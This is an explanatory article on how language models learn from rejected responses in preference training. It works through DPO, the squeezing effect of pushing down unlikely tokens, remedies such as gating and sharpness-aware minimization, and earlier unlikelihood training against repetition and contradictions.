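# What language models learn from the responses they are trained to reject

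## What does it mean to train a model on a rejected response?

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers build one in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training relies on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The model is trained to favour one, called the chosen response, and disfavour the other, called the rejected response.

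A rejected response may be gibberish, the output of a small and error-prone model, or a good answer with a single flaw. The same training formula applies to all three, but the model may learn different things from each. A model that has learned to avoid gibberish may have gained some general sense of quality, or it may have learned nothing about subtle mistakes.

### One problem, five answers

A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls remain? Here are one chosen response to this word problem and four candidates for the rejected one.

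| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | 12 trays of 8 rolls make 96 rolls. Subtracting the 59 sold gives 96 − 59 = 37, so 37 rolls remain. |
| Word salad | tray seven the of minus rolls green because forty were |
| Stray answer | The train covers 60 kilometres an hour for 3 hours, so it travels 180 kilometres. |
| Clumsy attempt | There is 12 trays and 8 rolls so 12 + 8 = 20. Baker sell 59. 59 − 20 = 39. Answer is 39 rolls. |
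| Near miss | 12 trays of 8 rolls make 96 rolls. Subtracting the 59 sold gives 96 − 59 = 47, so 47 rolls remain. |

The word salad and the stray answer are degenerate negatives, meaning rejected responses that are obviously bad. A reader can reject both without checking any arithmetic, although the stray answer is fluent and would be correct for some other question. The near miss is a hard negative, which resembles the good answer but fails in one small respect. The clumsy attempt falls between these two types. Its grammar is poor and its method is wrong, so a model could learn to disfavour it for either reason, and bad grammar is easier to pick up. Bad grammar is then a shortcut feature, a surface difference that separates good responses from bad ones in the training data but isn't what makes them good or bad.

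### The probability of an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the model has written "96 − 59 =" and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 4 for "37", 2 for "47" and 1 for "27". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

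The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Practitioners work with the logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and π the model. This sum is the response's log-likelihood. *Course Prereqs*, Lambert's teaching slides on post-training, gives two practical reasons for using the logarithm: products of many small probabilities become too small for a computer to represent, and sums are easier to differentiate.

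Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the correct solution has a log-likelihood of −9. The near miss differs from it only in the faulty number and a later repeat of that number, which is almost certain once the model has written it the first time. Nearly all of the difference in log-likelihood therefore comes from one token, and the near miss has a log-likelihood of about −11. The word salad has ten tokens, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, so its log-likelihood is about −92.

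In supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step of post-training, developers show the model a prompt x with a good response y and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss −log π(y | x), which raises the response's log-likelihood. As Lambert explains, only the response's tokens count towards this loss, while the prompt conditions the prediction. At each position in the response, the target is the token that actually comes next. The loss has no term for wrong answers, so the wrong answer "47" loses probability only because the correct answer "37" gains it.

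### From good examples to comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. But a comparison is a single judgment about two finished texts, not a target for the next token, so it must be converted into a number that training can use.

The standard conversion is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

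P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the correct solution has a reward of 2 and the clumsy attempt has a reward of 0, a judge prefers the correct solution about 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this percentage.

Early systems learned r with a separate network, the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes how labellers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking served as a comparison. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that output one number, and its loss was −log σ of the reward difference. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

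A rejected response is one ranked below the other response in its pair, and it may still be pretty good. For example, ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. The second-place answer is preferred in seven of its eight pairs and rejected only when paired with the first-place answer.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that the reinforcement learning already had: earn high reward, but pay a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The best possible model under that goal has a known form:

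π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. However, solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

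L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and π the model in training. Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, which is β times the change in a response's log-likelihood since training began. Their difference is the margin. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that much of current practice uses a β between 0.03 and 0.1.

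Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the correct solution's log-likelihood by 2 and lowered the clumsy attempt's by 8. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8, the margin is 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the correct solution's log-likelihood had fallen by 5 and the clumsy attempt's by 15, because the loss depends only on the margin. Before training, the implicit reward is zero for both the word salad, with a log-likelihood of −92, and the correct solution, with −9, because it measures the change in a response's log-likelihood and not the log-likelihood itself.

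The gradient of this loss, which gives the direction in which training moves the parameters, has two parts. One raises the probability of the chosen response, as supervised fine-tuning would, and the other lowers the probability of the rejected response by the reverse operation. The same weight multiplies both parts and shrinks as the margin grows. Wang, Wang and colleagues call these parts positive and negative learning in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They note that the loss for negative learning alone has no lower bound and specifies no target. For example, training a model not to write "47" doesn't specify which other token in the vocabulary it should write instead, as training it to write "37" would.

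Pan and colleagues also derive what the model would learn if training fully minimized the loss, for chosen and rejected responses drawn independently of each other. The model would multiply the reference probability of each answer by a ratio raised to the power 1/β, then rescale. The ratio is how common the answer is among chosen responses divided by how common it is among rejected ones. With β at 0.1, an answer twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, before rescaling. Real training stops well short of this minimum, but the formula is still a good guide to what a rejected response does, which is to provide a contrast with the chosen ones. The model can learn from any difference between the two sets, whether or not the developers intended it to.

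### Where rejected responses come from

People still produce some of this data. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a set of 5,386 pairs in which experts wrote 91% of the preferred answers and several language models wrote the rejected ones. The expert judgement is valuable, but most pairs also contrast human prose with machine prose. If a model can detect that difference, it could use it as a shortcut for telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

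More often the pairs are synthetic. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a strong model judges the outputs of other models in most popular datasets for DPO and related methods. The judged answers can also come from the model being trained. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers per prompt from their own fine-tuned model, had a larger model score them, and took the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to favor answers by their length.

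A cheaper method takes the rejected response from a weaker model and doesn't use a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and assumed that the larger model's were better. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two openly released models from 2025, were trained on pairs from models much further apart in size, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

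Model size is a noisy label for quality, though. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) drew one answer each from a stronger and a weaker model and had a reward model pick the better one. It picked the stronger model's answer roughly 70% of the time, so always labelling that answer as chosen would contradict the reward model on the other 30% of pairs. Some of those rejected answers are presumably false negatives, meaning good responses marked as bad. This is easy to fix when answers can be checked, as they can in mathematics but not in essay questions. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) generates rejected mathematics solutions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then drops any that reach the right final answer.

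Developers can also create a rejected response by deliberately damaging a good one. *SeaPO* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model rewrite a response to contain a specified error, and a second prompt for checking whether the error is there. *StructReward* (2026) keeps the damaged answer close to the correct one by having a strong model rewrite exactly one step of a correct solution. Automatic checks discard any sample in which more than one step changed.

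Researchers use word salad as a control, though hardly anyone would use it to build a product. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used programming problems to recreate nearly the whole range of rejected responses in the baker's example. Their rejected responses included the student model's own failed programs, failed programs from smaller models, those same programs reassigned to other prompts, versions with the code tokens shuffled, and gibberish of matching length. For each student, they kept the prompts, the chosen responses and the training budget fixed, so any difference in the results comes from the rejected responses.

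Data is on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, strictly on-policy data must come from the model in its current state, after the latest update. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary to Lambert's textbook, people who work on preference training use the term more loosely and include samples from the checkpoint that training started from. The LLM-jp-4 pairs are on-policy in this loose sense. For most capable models, the clumsy attempt and the word salad would be off-policy in either sense.

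### Avoidance, detection and new failures

"Learning what is bad" can mean several things. The simplest is avoidance, where the model produces the bad response less often after training. Researchers measure avoidance by sampling answers and counting failures, or by checking whether the rejected response's log-likelihood has dropped. The DPO loss directly pushes this log-likelihood down, at least relative to that of the chosen response.

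Detection means telling a bad response from a good one, whether the model is shown both or just one. One test is to show the model the near miss, ask whether the solution is right, and see whether it answers no. Rafailov and colleagues made a similar distinction when they introduced DPO. They wanted a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it could correct them, but to favor good code in its own writing. The DPO loss directly addresses only the second goal. It changes the probability of answers that follow the baker's problem. A request to check an answer is a different prompt, with the proposed solution in the input and a yes or no as the output, and no term in the loss refers to it. Both tasks use the same parameters, so training on one may well affect the other, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does.

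Researchers who want a model to detect errors tend to train for that separately. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) uses one set of DPO pairs for solving problems and another for verifying answers, where the chosen response gives the correct verdict. StructReward likewise uses its one-step corruptions as exercises in finding the error and picking the sound version. The model therefore learns to produce the right diagnosis, and the loss never lowers the probability of the corrupted solution. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), a trained gate decides whether to keep each new step of a solution or sample it again. Across three reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, the gate raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points over a single pass, so the models were evidently still writing bad steps that a trained check could catch.

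An outside program can compute a DPO-trained model's implicit reward for any answer by comparing the probabilities that the model and its reference model assign to that answer. This reward might be higher for the correct solution than for the near miss even if the model labels the near miss correct when prompted to judge it. Good "reward accuracy" in a paper therefore doesn't show that the model can detect the error when prompted.

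Either ability may or may not extend to failures that never appeared in training. A new subtraction with the same kind of slip is close to the baker's near miss. A solution that subtracts correctly but counts 13 trays is further from it, and a faulty legal argument is much further.

Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the others. A model may stop writing "47" but still accept it from a pupil, or flag it every time but still write it on one attempt in nine. A model that gets both right on subtraction may never detect the thirteenth tray.

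## Where does the probability go when a bad response is pushed down?

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the other tokens must together gain whatever probability a rejected token loses. The softmax function, not the training loss, determines which tokens gain, and it favours the token that was already most likely. If the rejected token was very unlikely to begin with, the most likely token can gain far more than the rejected token loses, and the difference comes from tokens that nobody marked as bad.

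### One step of training

Take a single prediction with scores z and probabilities p, and let k be the token that training pushes down. The quantity to reduce is

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its slope with respect to the rejected token's own score is 1 − pₖ. With respect to the score of any other token i, the slope is −pᵢ. A gradient step of size η moves every score against its slope:

- zₖ falls by η(1 − pₖ)
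- zᵢ rises by η pᵢ, for every other token i

So every other score goes up, but by different amounts. The score of a token with probability 0.60 rises sixty times as much as that of a token with probability 0.01.

The table shows the effect of one such step on four tokens. The step size, η = 1, is much larger than in real training, to make the changes visible.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B | After pushing down A |
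|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.809 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.110 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D adds 0.083 to A's probability, but only 0.008 of that comes from D, while 0.047 comes from B and 0.028 from C. Pushing down B adds 0.209 to A, of which 0.190 comes from B. Pushing down A raises B, C and D.

For small steps, there is a simple rule for which tokens gain. The probability of token i changes by about

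η pᵢ (pᵢ + pₖ − S), where S = Σⱼ pⱼ²

S is larger when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens, and here it is 0.46. A token gains only if its own probability plus the rejected token's probability exceeds S. When D is rejected, only A gains, because it is the only other token with a probability above 0.45. When A is rejected, every other token gains. If all the tokens were equally likely, pushing one down would raise all the others equally. The lopsided result from rejecting D requires a peaked distribution and an unlikely rejected token, and language models produce peaked distributions most of the time.

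Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that in this simple setting the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on the shape of the distribution. In one demonstration with 50 possible outputs, they pushed down an output with a probability of roughly one in 100,000. The probability of the top output rose sharply, and even the next most likely outputs, which had been fairly likely, lost probability.

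Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, offers an intuition for where the probability goes. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores. One way to lower that probability is to increase the sum, and raising the highest score increases it fastest.

### What garbage adds

In the baker's problem, the model has written "96 − 59 =" and gives "37" a probability of 0.84, "47" a probability of 0.11 and "27" a probability of 0.04. Suppose training pushes down the word "green" here, where its probability is almost zero. After one step with η = 1, the probability of "37" rises to 0.92 and that of "47" falls to 0.06. The model now makes the subtraction error about half as often, as if it had learned some arithmetic.

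But if the model had started with 0.84 on "47", the same step would have raised the wrong answer to 0.92. The three numbers would have been the same if training had pushed down "because" instead of "green", since the rise in each score depends on that token's own probability and not on which unlikely word training rejects. In this simple setting, then, rejecting garbage makes the model more confident in whatever it already preferred and teaches it nothing about what makes an answer wrong.

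The logarithm is partly responsible. Lowering pₖ itself, instead of log pₖ, multiplies the whole update by pₖ, so each other score rises by η pₖ pᵢ. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) both derive this version for reinforcement learning. For token D, the step is a hundred times smaller, and A gains about 0.001 instead of 0.083, so rejecting a nearly impossible token has almost no effect. The most likely alternative still gets the largest rise in score. *Anchored Policy Optimization* therefore argues that repeated negative feedback of this kind takes probability away from valid but less likely lines of reasoning that a model might otherwise explore.

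DPO works with log-probabilities, so it lacks this protection. Its weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the margin starts at zero for both incoherent and nearly correct rejected responses, so both get the same weight at first. With β at 0.1, the weight drops to a fifth of its starting value only after the gap between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses has widened by 22. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that the weight on moderately easy negatives is too large to prevent squeezing for much of training.

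### Following the probability through training

Ren and Sutherland tested whether real language models behave this way. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. Each training set had 5,000 pairs from one of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. To see where the probability went, they took 500 of the training prompts and tracked the log-likelihoods of 14 kinds of response to each. These included the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, chosen responses to other prompts, random English sentences and strings of shuffled words.

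They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The shuffled words started out very unlikely and became steadily less likely, before any training on rejected responses began. The loss had no term for them, but raising the probability of the chosen responses was enough to lower theirs. Rejected responses and rephrasings of the chosen ones became more likely at first, because they resembled the chosen ones, and less likely later.

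Under DPO, by contrast, almost every tracked kind of response lost probability, and none had gained any by the end. In several runs the chosen response rose briefly before it too declined. The margin between chosen and rejected responses still kept widening, as it should. Rephrasings of rejected responses also fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, so the contrast carried over to wording that the model had never trained on.

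The probability went to the model's most likely next tokens. Ren and Sutherland took the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, given the chosen response's text up to that point, and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself by less, from −130 to −90.

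A model's top choices don't necessarily make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why models sometimes keep repeating the same phrase after too much DPO. They also found that longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the later decline steeper. The squeezing effect predicts this, because extra fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

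*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M trained on 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected responses by 26.4, while that of the model's top choices rose by 5.9. The log-likelihood of unrelated responses fell by 27.6, slightly more than that of the rejected ones.

The effect varies a lot by model and dataset. On the same dataset, the chosen response fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.1. All these models use the same softmax formula, so we can't predict from the formula alone how much a given model's chosen responses will fall.

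### Making the bad response likely first

If pushing down unlikely responses causes the trouble, one remedy is to make them likely first. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, as if both were good, and then ran ordinary DPO. Teaching the model responses it will soon unlearn makes sense because rejected responses in preference datasets are often reasonable, and DPO's push is strong enough to lower their probability again.

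They compared this with the usual procedure on Qwen1.5-1.8B, using 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which of the two models gave the better answer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had trained on both responses.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
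| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra training made the model slightly worse, as one would expect from imitating worse answers. After DPO, that model was ahead at every checkpoint, although its advantage was much smaller when Claude 3 Haiku was the judge. The log-likelihoods moved as predicted. Those of the tracked responses fell more slowly than under the usual procedure, and those of the top choices ended lower. The comparison left out degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition. Ren and Sutherland report that these were less common with their method, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

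The remedy worked less well in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment on Pythia-410M. The chosen response fell by 12.2 with the extra fine-tuning and by 11.9 without it, though unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. Making the rejected response likelier beforehand apparently limits the fall in unrelated responses without reliably protecting the chosen one. One possible reason is that DPO keeps pushing the rejected response down after it has become unlikely again, which is the situation the remedy was meant to avoid.

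### Turning down the push

Another approach is to watch the rejected response's probability during training and ease off once it gets low. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's part of the DPO margin by a number between zero and one, which they call a gate. In one version, the gate depends on the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities:

gate = σ(50 × (mean token probability − 0.10))

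The baker's word salad has a mean token probability of 0.0001, so its gate is about 0.007, which removes more than 99% of the direct push. The near miss has a log-likelihood of −11 over roughly 30 tokens, which gives a mean token probability of about 0.7. Its gate is almost 1, so training pushes it down as usual.

With the gate, the chosen response rose by 1.2 on Pythia-410M instead of falling by 11.9. Unrelated responses fell by only 1.4, and rejected responses still fell by 7.3. The chosen response also rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Limiting the margin had a similar but weaker effect. Under IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, the chosen response fell by 1.0.

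This is good evidence that most of the push on already unlikely responses wasn't needed to keep them unlikely. The evidence about answer quality is weaker, because language-model judges preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. The gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the pull on the chosen response strong for longer, and some of the improvement may come from that.

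Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their "cooling weight" reduces the push on a rejected caption as its average token log-probability falls. They trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on 10,000 simple captioning examples, once with plain DPO and once with the cooling weight. The plain DPO model often put more than 80% of the probability on a single next token, compared with 50–60% for the cooled model. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under plain DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with cooling. On CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match those written by people, the plain DPO model reached 137.2 and the cooled model 142.6.

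They also removed parts of their method one at a time. These results bear more directly on easy negatives:

| Version | CIDEr (captions) | MMMU (questions about images) | MMBench (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |
| Same fixed weight for every rejected caption | 141.5 | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| No preference training at all | 140.7 | 72.9% | 86.7% |
| Extremely easy negatives left in | 137.4 | 73.4% | 87.4% |

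Preference training with the extremely easy negatives left in produced worse captions than no preference training, but slightly better results on the two question-answering benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues credit the cooling weight as the main source of their gains, but it played a smaller role in their own results. Using a fixed weight instead lowered the CIDEr score by only 1.1 points, while leaving in the easiest negatives lowered it by 5.2.

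### Curvature as the cause

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace squeezing to curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the scores move. They follow the gap between the model's probabilities and a distribution that puts all the probability on one token. The gap shrinks when the model is trained towards that token and widens when the token is pushed down, in both cases changing fastest along the directions with the highest curvature.

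In the four-token example, the direction with the highest curvature, about 0.41, trades A against B. The direction that mostly trades D against everything else has a curvature of about 0.013. When training pushes down D, the part of the gap that lies between A and B therefore grows about thirty times as fast, in proportion, as the part that involves D. The gap between A and B widens while D, the target, hardly changes. Softmax curvature depends only on the probabilities, so this is a more detailed description of Ren and Sutherland's mechanism, not an alternative to it.

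Sharpness-aware minimization is a different possible remedy. It shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This discourages movement along sharply curved directions. The full method nearly doubles training time, but Luo and colleagues shift only the model's output layer, which adds 2–3%.

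In both GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the log-likelihoods of the chosen responses, slowed the fall of those of the rejected responses, and kept those of the most confident responses from rising. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response 60.5% of the time, up from 56.4% with plain DPO. On a summarization task, that rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6%.

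These figures, however, come from the best of three settings for the shift. A shift ten times larger cut the summarization figure to 29.9%, well below plain DPO. So curvature explains the direction of the effect well, but correcting for it requires tuning the size of the shift.

### From one token to a whole response

The four-token calculation leaves out the chosen response, which DPO pushes up while it pushes the rejected one down. Where both responses continue the same text, the two pushes' effects on the other tokens' scores cancel, so the chosen token's score rises by η, the rejected token's score falls by η, and no other score changes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and leave how the two pushes interact to later work.

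In the baker's example, the near miss matches the correct solution up to "96 − 59 =", so at the next token training moves probability from "47" to "37". No squeezing happens there, though similar pairs can lower the chosen response's probability in another way. The word salad diverges from the correct solution at its first word. After that, training lowers the probability of each word given the salad before it, such as "tray seven the of", and nothing in the chosen response offsets this.

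A model will almost never write "tray seven the of" by itself, so a more peaked distribution after those words does no direct harm. It can only affect ordinary text through the parameters that all contexts share. According to Ren, how much another context is affected depends on how severe the squeezing is and how similarly the network treats the two contexts. Garbage's low probability makes the squeezing severe where it happens, but its strangeness may keep the damage from spreading to ordinary text.

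The calculation can't determine which factor has the larger effect. It covers one token and one training step, and it assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed while only the last layer learns. Real training takes thousands of small steps, changes the features and affects many positions at once. For real training, Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable, and they found support for this in their training runs. Even so, their proofs cover only the simple setting, and their evidence for language models consists of measured trends.

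Those measurements don't settle whether garbage makes squeezing worse either. The rejected responses in Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback are mostly reasonable answers that ranked lower. Ren and Sutherland tracked shuffled words as probes, and in side experiments they fine-tuned a model to produce them, but they never used them as the rejected response in DPO. Their experiments therefore show squeezing with ordinary, moderately unlikely rejected responses. The prediction that shuffled words would make it worse is an extrapolation from the formula.

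## What did unlikelihood training teach models about bad text?

Unlikelihood training, introduced four years before DPO, was one of the first systematic tests of training language models on examples of what not to write. Researchers first used the unlikelihood loss against endless repetition, a very obvious kind of bad text, and later against contradictions and wrong answers. In each case the models mostly stopped doing what the loss penalized, but there is much less evidence that they learned what makes a text bad.

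### Penalizing repetition

Language models in 2019 often got stuck in loops. Given the opening of an article about a song in several languages, one model listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured the problem in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100 by always choosing the most likely word (greedy decoding). In its continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

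The token-level version of unlikelihood training takes the ordinary next-word loss and adds a penalty for a list of wrong words:

L = −log p(xₜ) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over every c in C

Here xₜ is the correct next word, C contains every earlier word in the passage except xₜ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to label anything to build C, but the list is crude because it usually includes "the", which good writers repeat often.

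In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and training penalizes each word in it that belongs to a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 fine-tuning updates, about half with this penalty and the rest with ordinary training.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Different words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.6 |
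| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 13,100 | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Perplexity hardly changed, so the penalties did little harm to general language ability.

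Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of 50 comparisons. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty in 57% of 30, which could easily be chance. The usual remedy for loops at the time was nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the most likely words instead of always taking the top one. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons, again within chance, although a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%. Human text still beat the best model's text in 64% of comparisons.

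The improvement depended only partly on identifying the repeats. As a control, Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 10% of the words in the model's continuations. Repetition on their validation data fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalized the actual repeats, so random penalties achieved almost 60% of the reduction. Many of the randomly chosen words were presumably repeats anyway, since the model's text was full of them, but random penalties are still a very imprecise signal of what is wrong with a text.

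The sequence-level penalty also did little to reduce the model's tendency to predict repeats in human text, though it broke the loops in the model's own writing. When the model predicted each next word of a real article, its top choice wrongly repeated a recent word 33.5% of the time, down from 35.2%. The contrast was sharper in GPT-2, a larger OpenAI model from 2019. The penalty cut repetition in GPT-2's continuations to 4.2%, compared with 46.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but wrong repeats on real articles rose slightly, from 30.5% to 31.7%.

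### How hard the loss pushes

The strength of the penalty depends on how likely the bad word already is. Let p be the probability of the penalized token k. By the chain rule, the slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to any score is 1/(1 − p) times the slope of p, and the slope of p is p times the slope of log p. Therefore

slope of −log(1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)] × slope of log p

The plain penalty on log p from the previous section gives every token a weight of 1. Unlikelihood training moves the scores in the same direction but multiplies the whole update by the odds p/(1 − p).

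| Penalized token | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the baker's word salad | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Token D in the four-token example | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "47" in the near miss | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Token B in the four-token example | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| A token with an even chance | 0.50 | 1 |
| A word the model is looping on | 0.90 | 9 |

When p is small, the odds nearly equal p, so the loss behaves much like the previous section's penalty on p itself, and squeezing is too small to matter.

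This makes the loss well suited to loops, where the bad word is the one the model is most likely to write. It also means that unlikelihood training on word salad would do almost nothing. It wouldn't damage the model, as a plain penalty might, but the model wouldn't learn anything either.

### Penalizing contradictions

A reader can spot repetition without understanding the text, but a contradiction can be fluent and is wrong only because of something said earlier. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same loss could teach a dialogue model to avoid contradictions.

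Li and colleagues took their data from Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations in which people played assigned characters. Crowdworkers had tagged the facts in each sentence, and the tags determined whether the second sentence was labelled as following from the first, contradicting it or neutral. Li and colleagues turned each pair into a prompt and a reply. They trained the model to produce the replies that followed or were neutral, and applied the unlikelihood penalty to every token of about 110,000 contradictory replies.

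The test paired each sentence with two possible replies, one of them contradictory, and measured how often the model gave the other reply lower perplexity. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Consistent reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first sentence, same conversation | 72% | 96% |
| Follows according to the tags only | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 18% | 78% |

Before unlikelihood training, the model preferred contradictions to neutral replies 82% of the time, probably because a contradiction reuses many words from the sentence it contradicts. Training raised the average perplexity of contradictions from 12.5 to 248.9, but raised perplexity on ordinary dialogue only from 11.4 to 11.9. In full conversations, the trained model preferred neutral replies to contradictory ones 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%.

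The model learned to make the same reply more or less likely depending on what the speaker had said, which it couldn't have done if it had only learned to avoid certain words. In one example, when the speaker says they do not like running, training raised the perplexity of the reply "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker says they do like running, training lowered the perplexity of the same reply from 26.2 to 3.1.

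In another example, the contradictory reply differs from the speaker's sentence by only one number. The speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years, and the reply repeats the sentence with "fifteen" in place of "12". Its perplexity rose from 3.1 to 17.6, above the consistent reply's 3.8. But Li and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the model detected a changed number.

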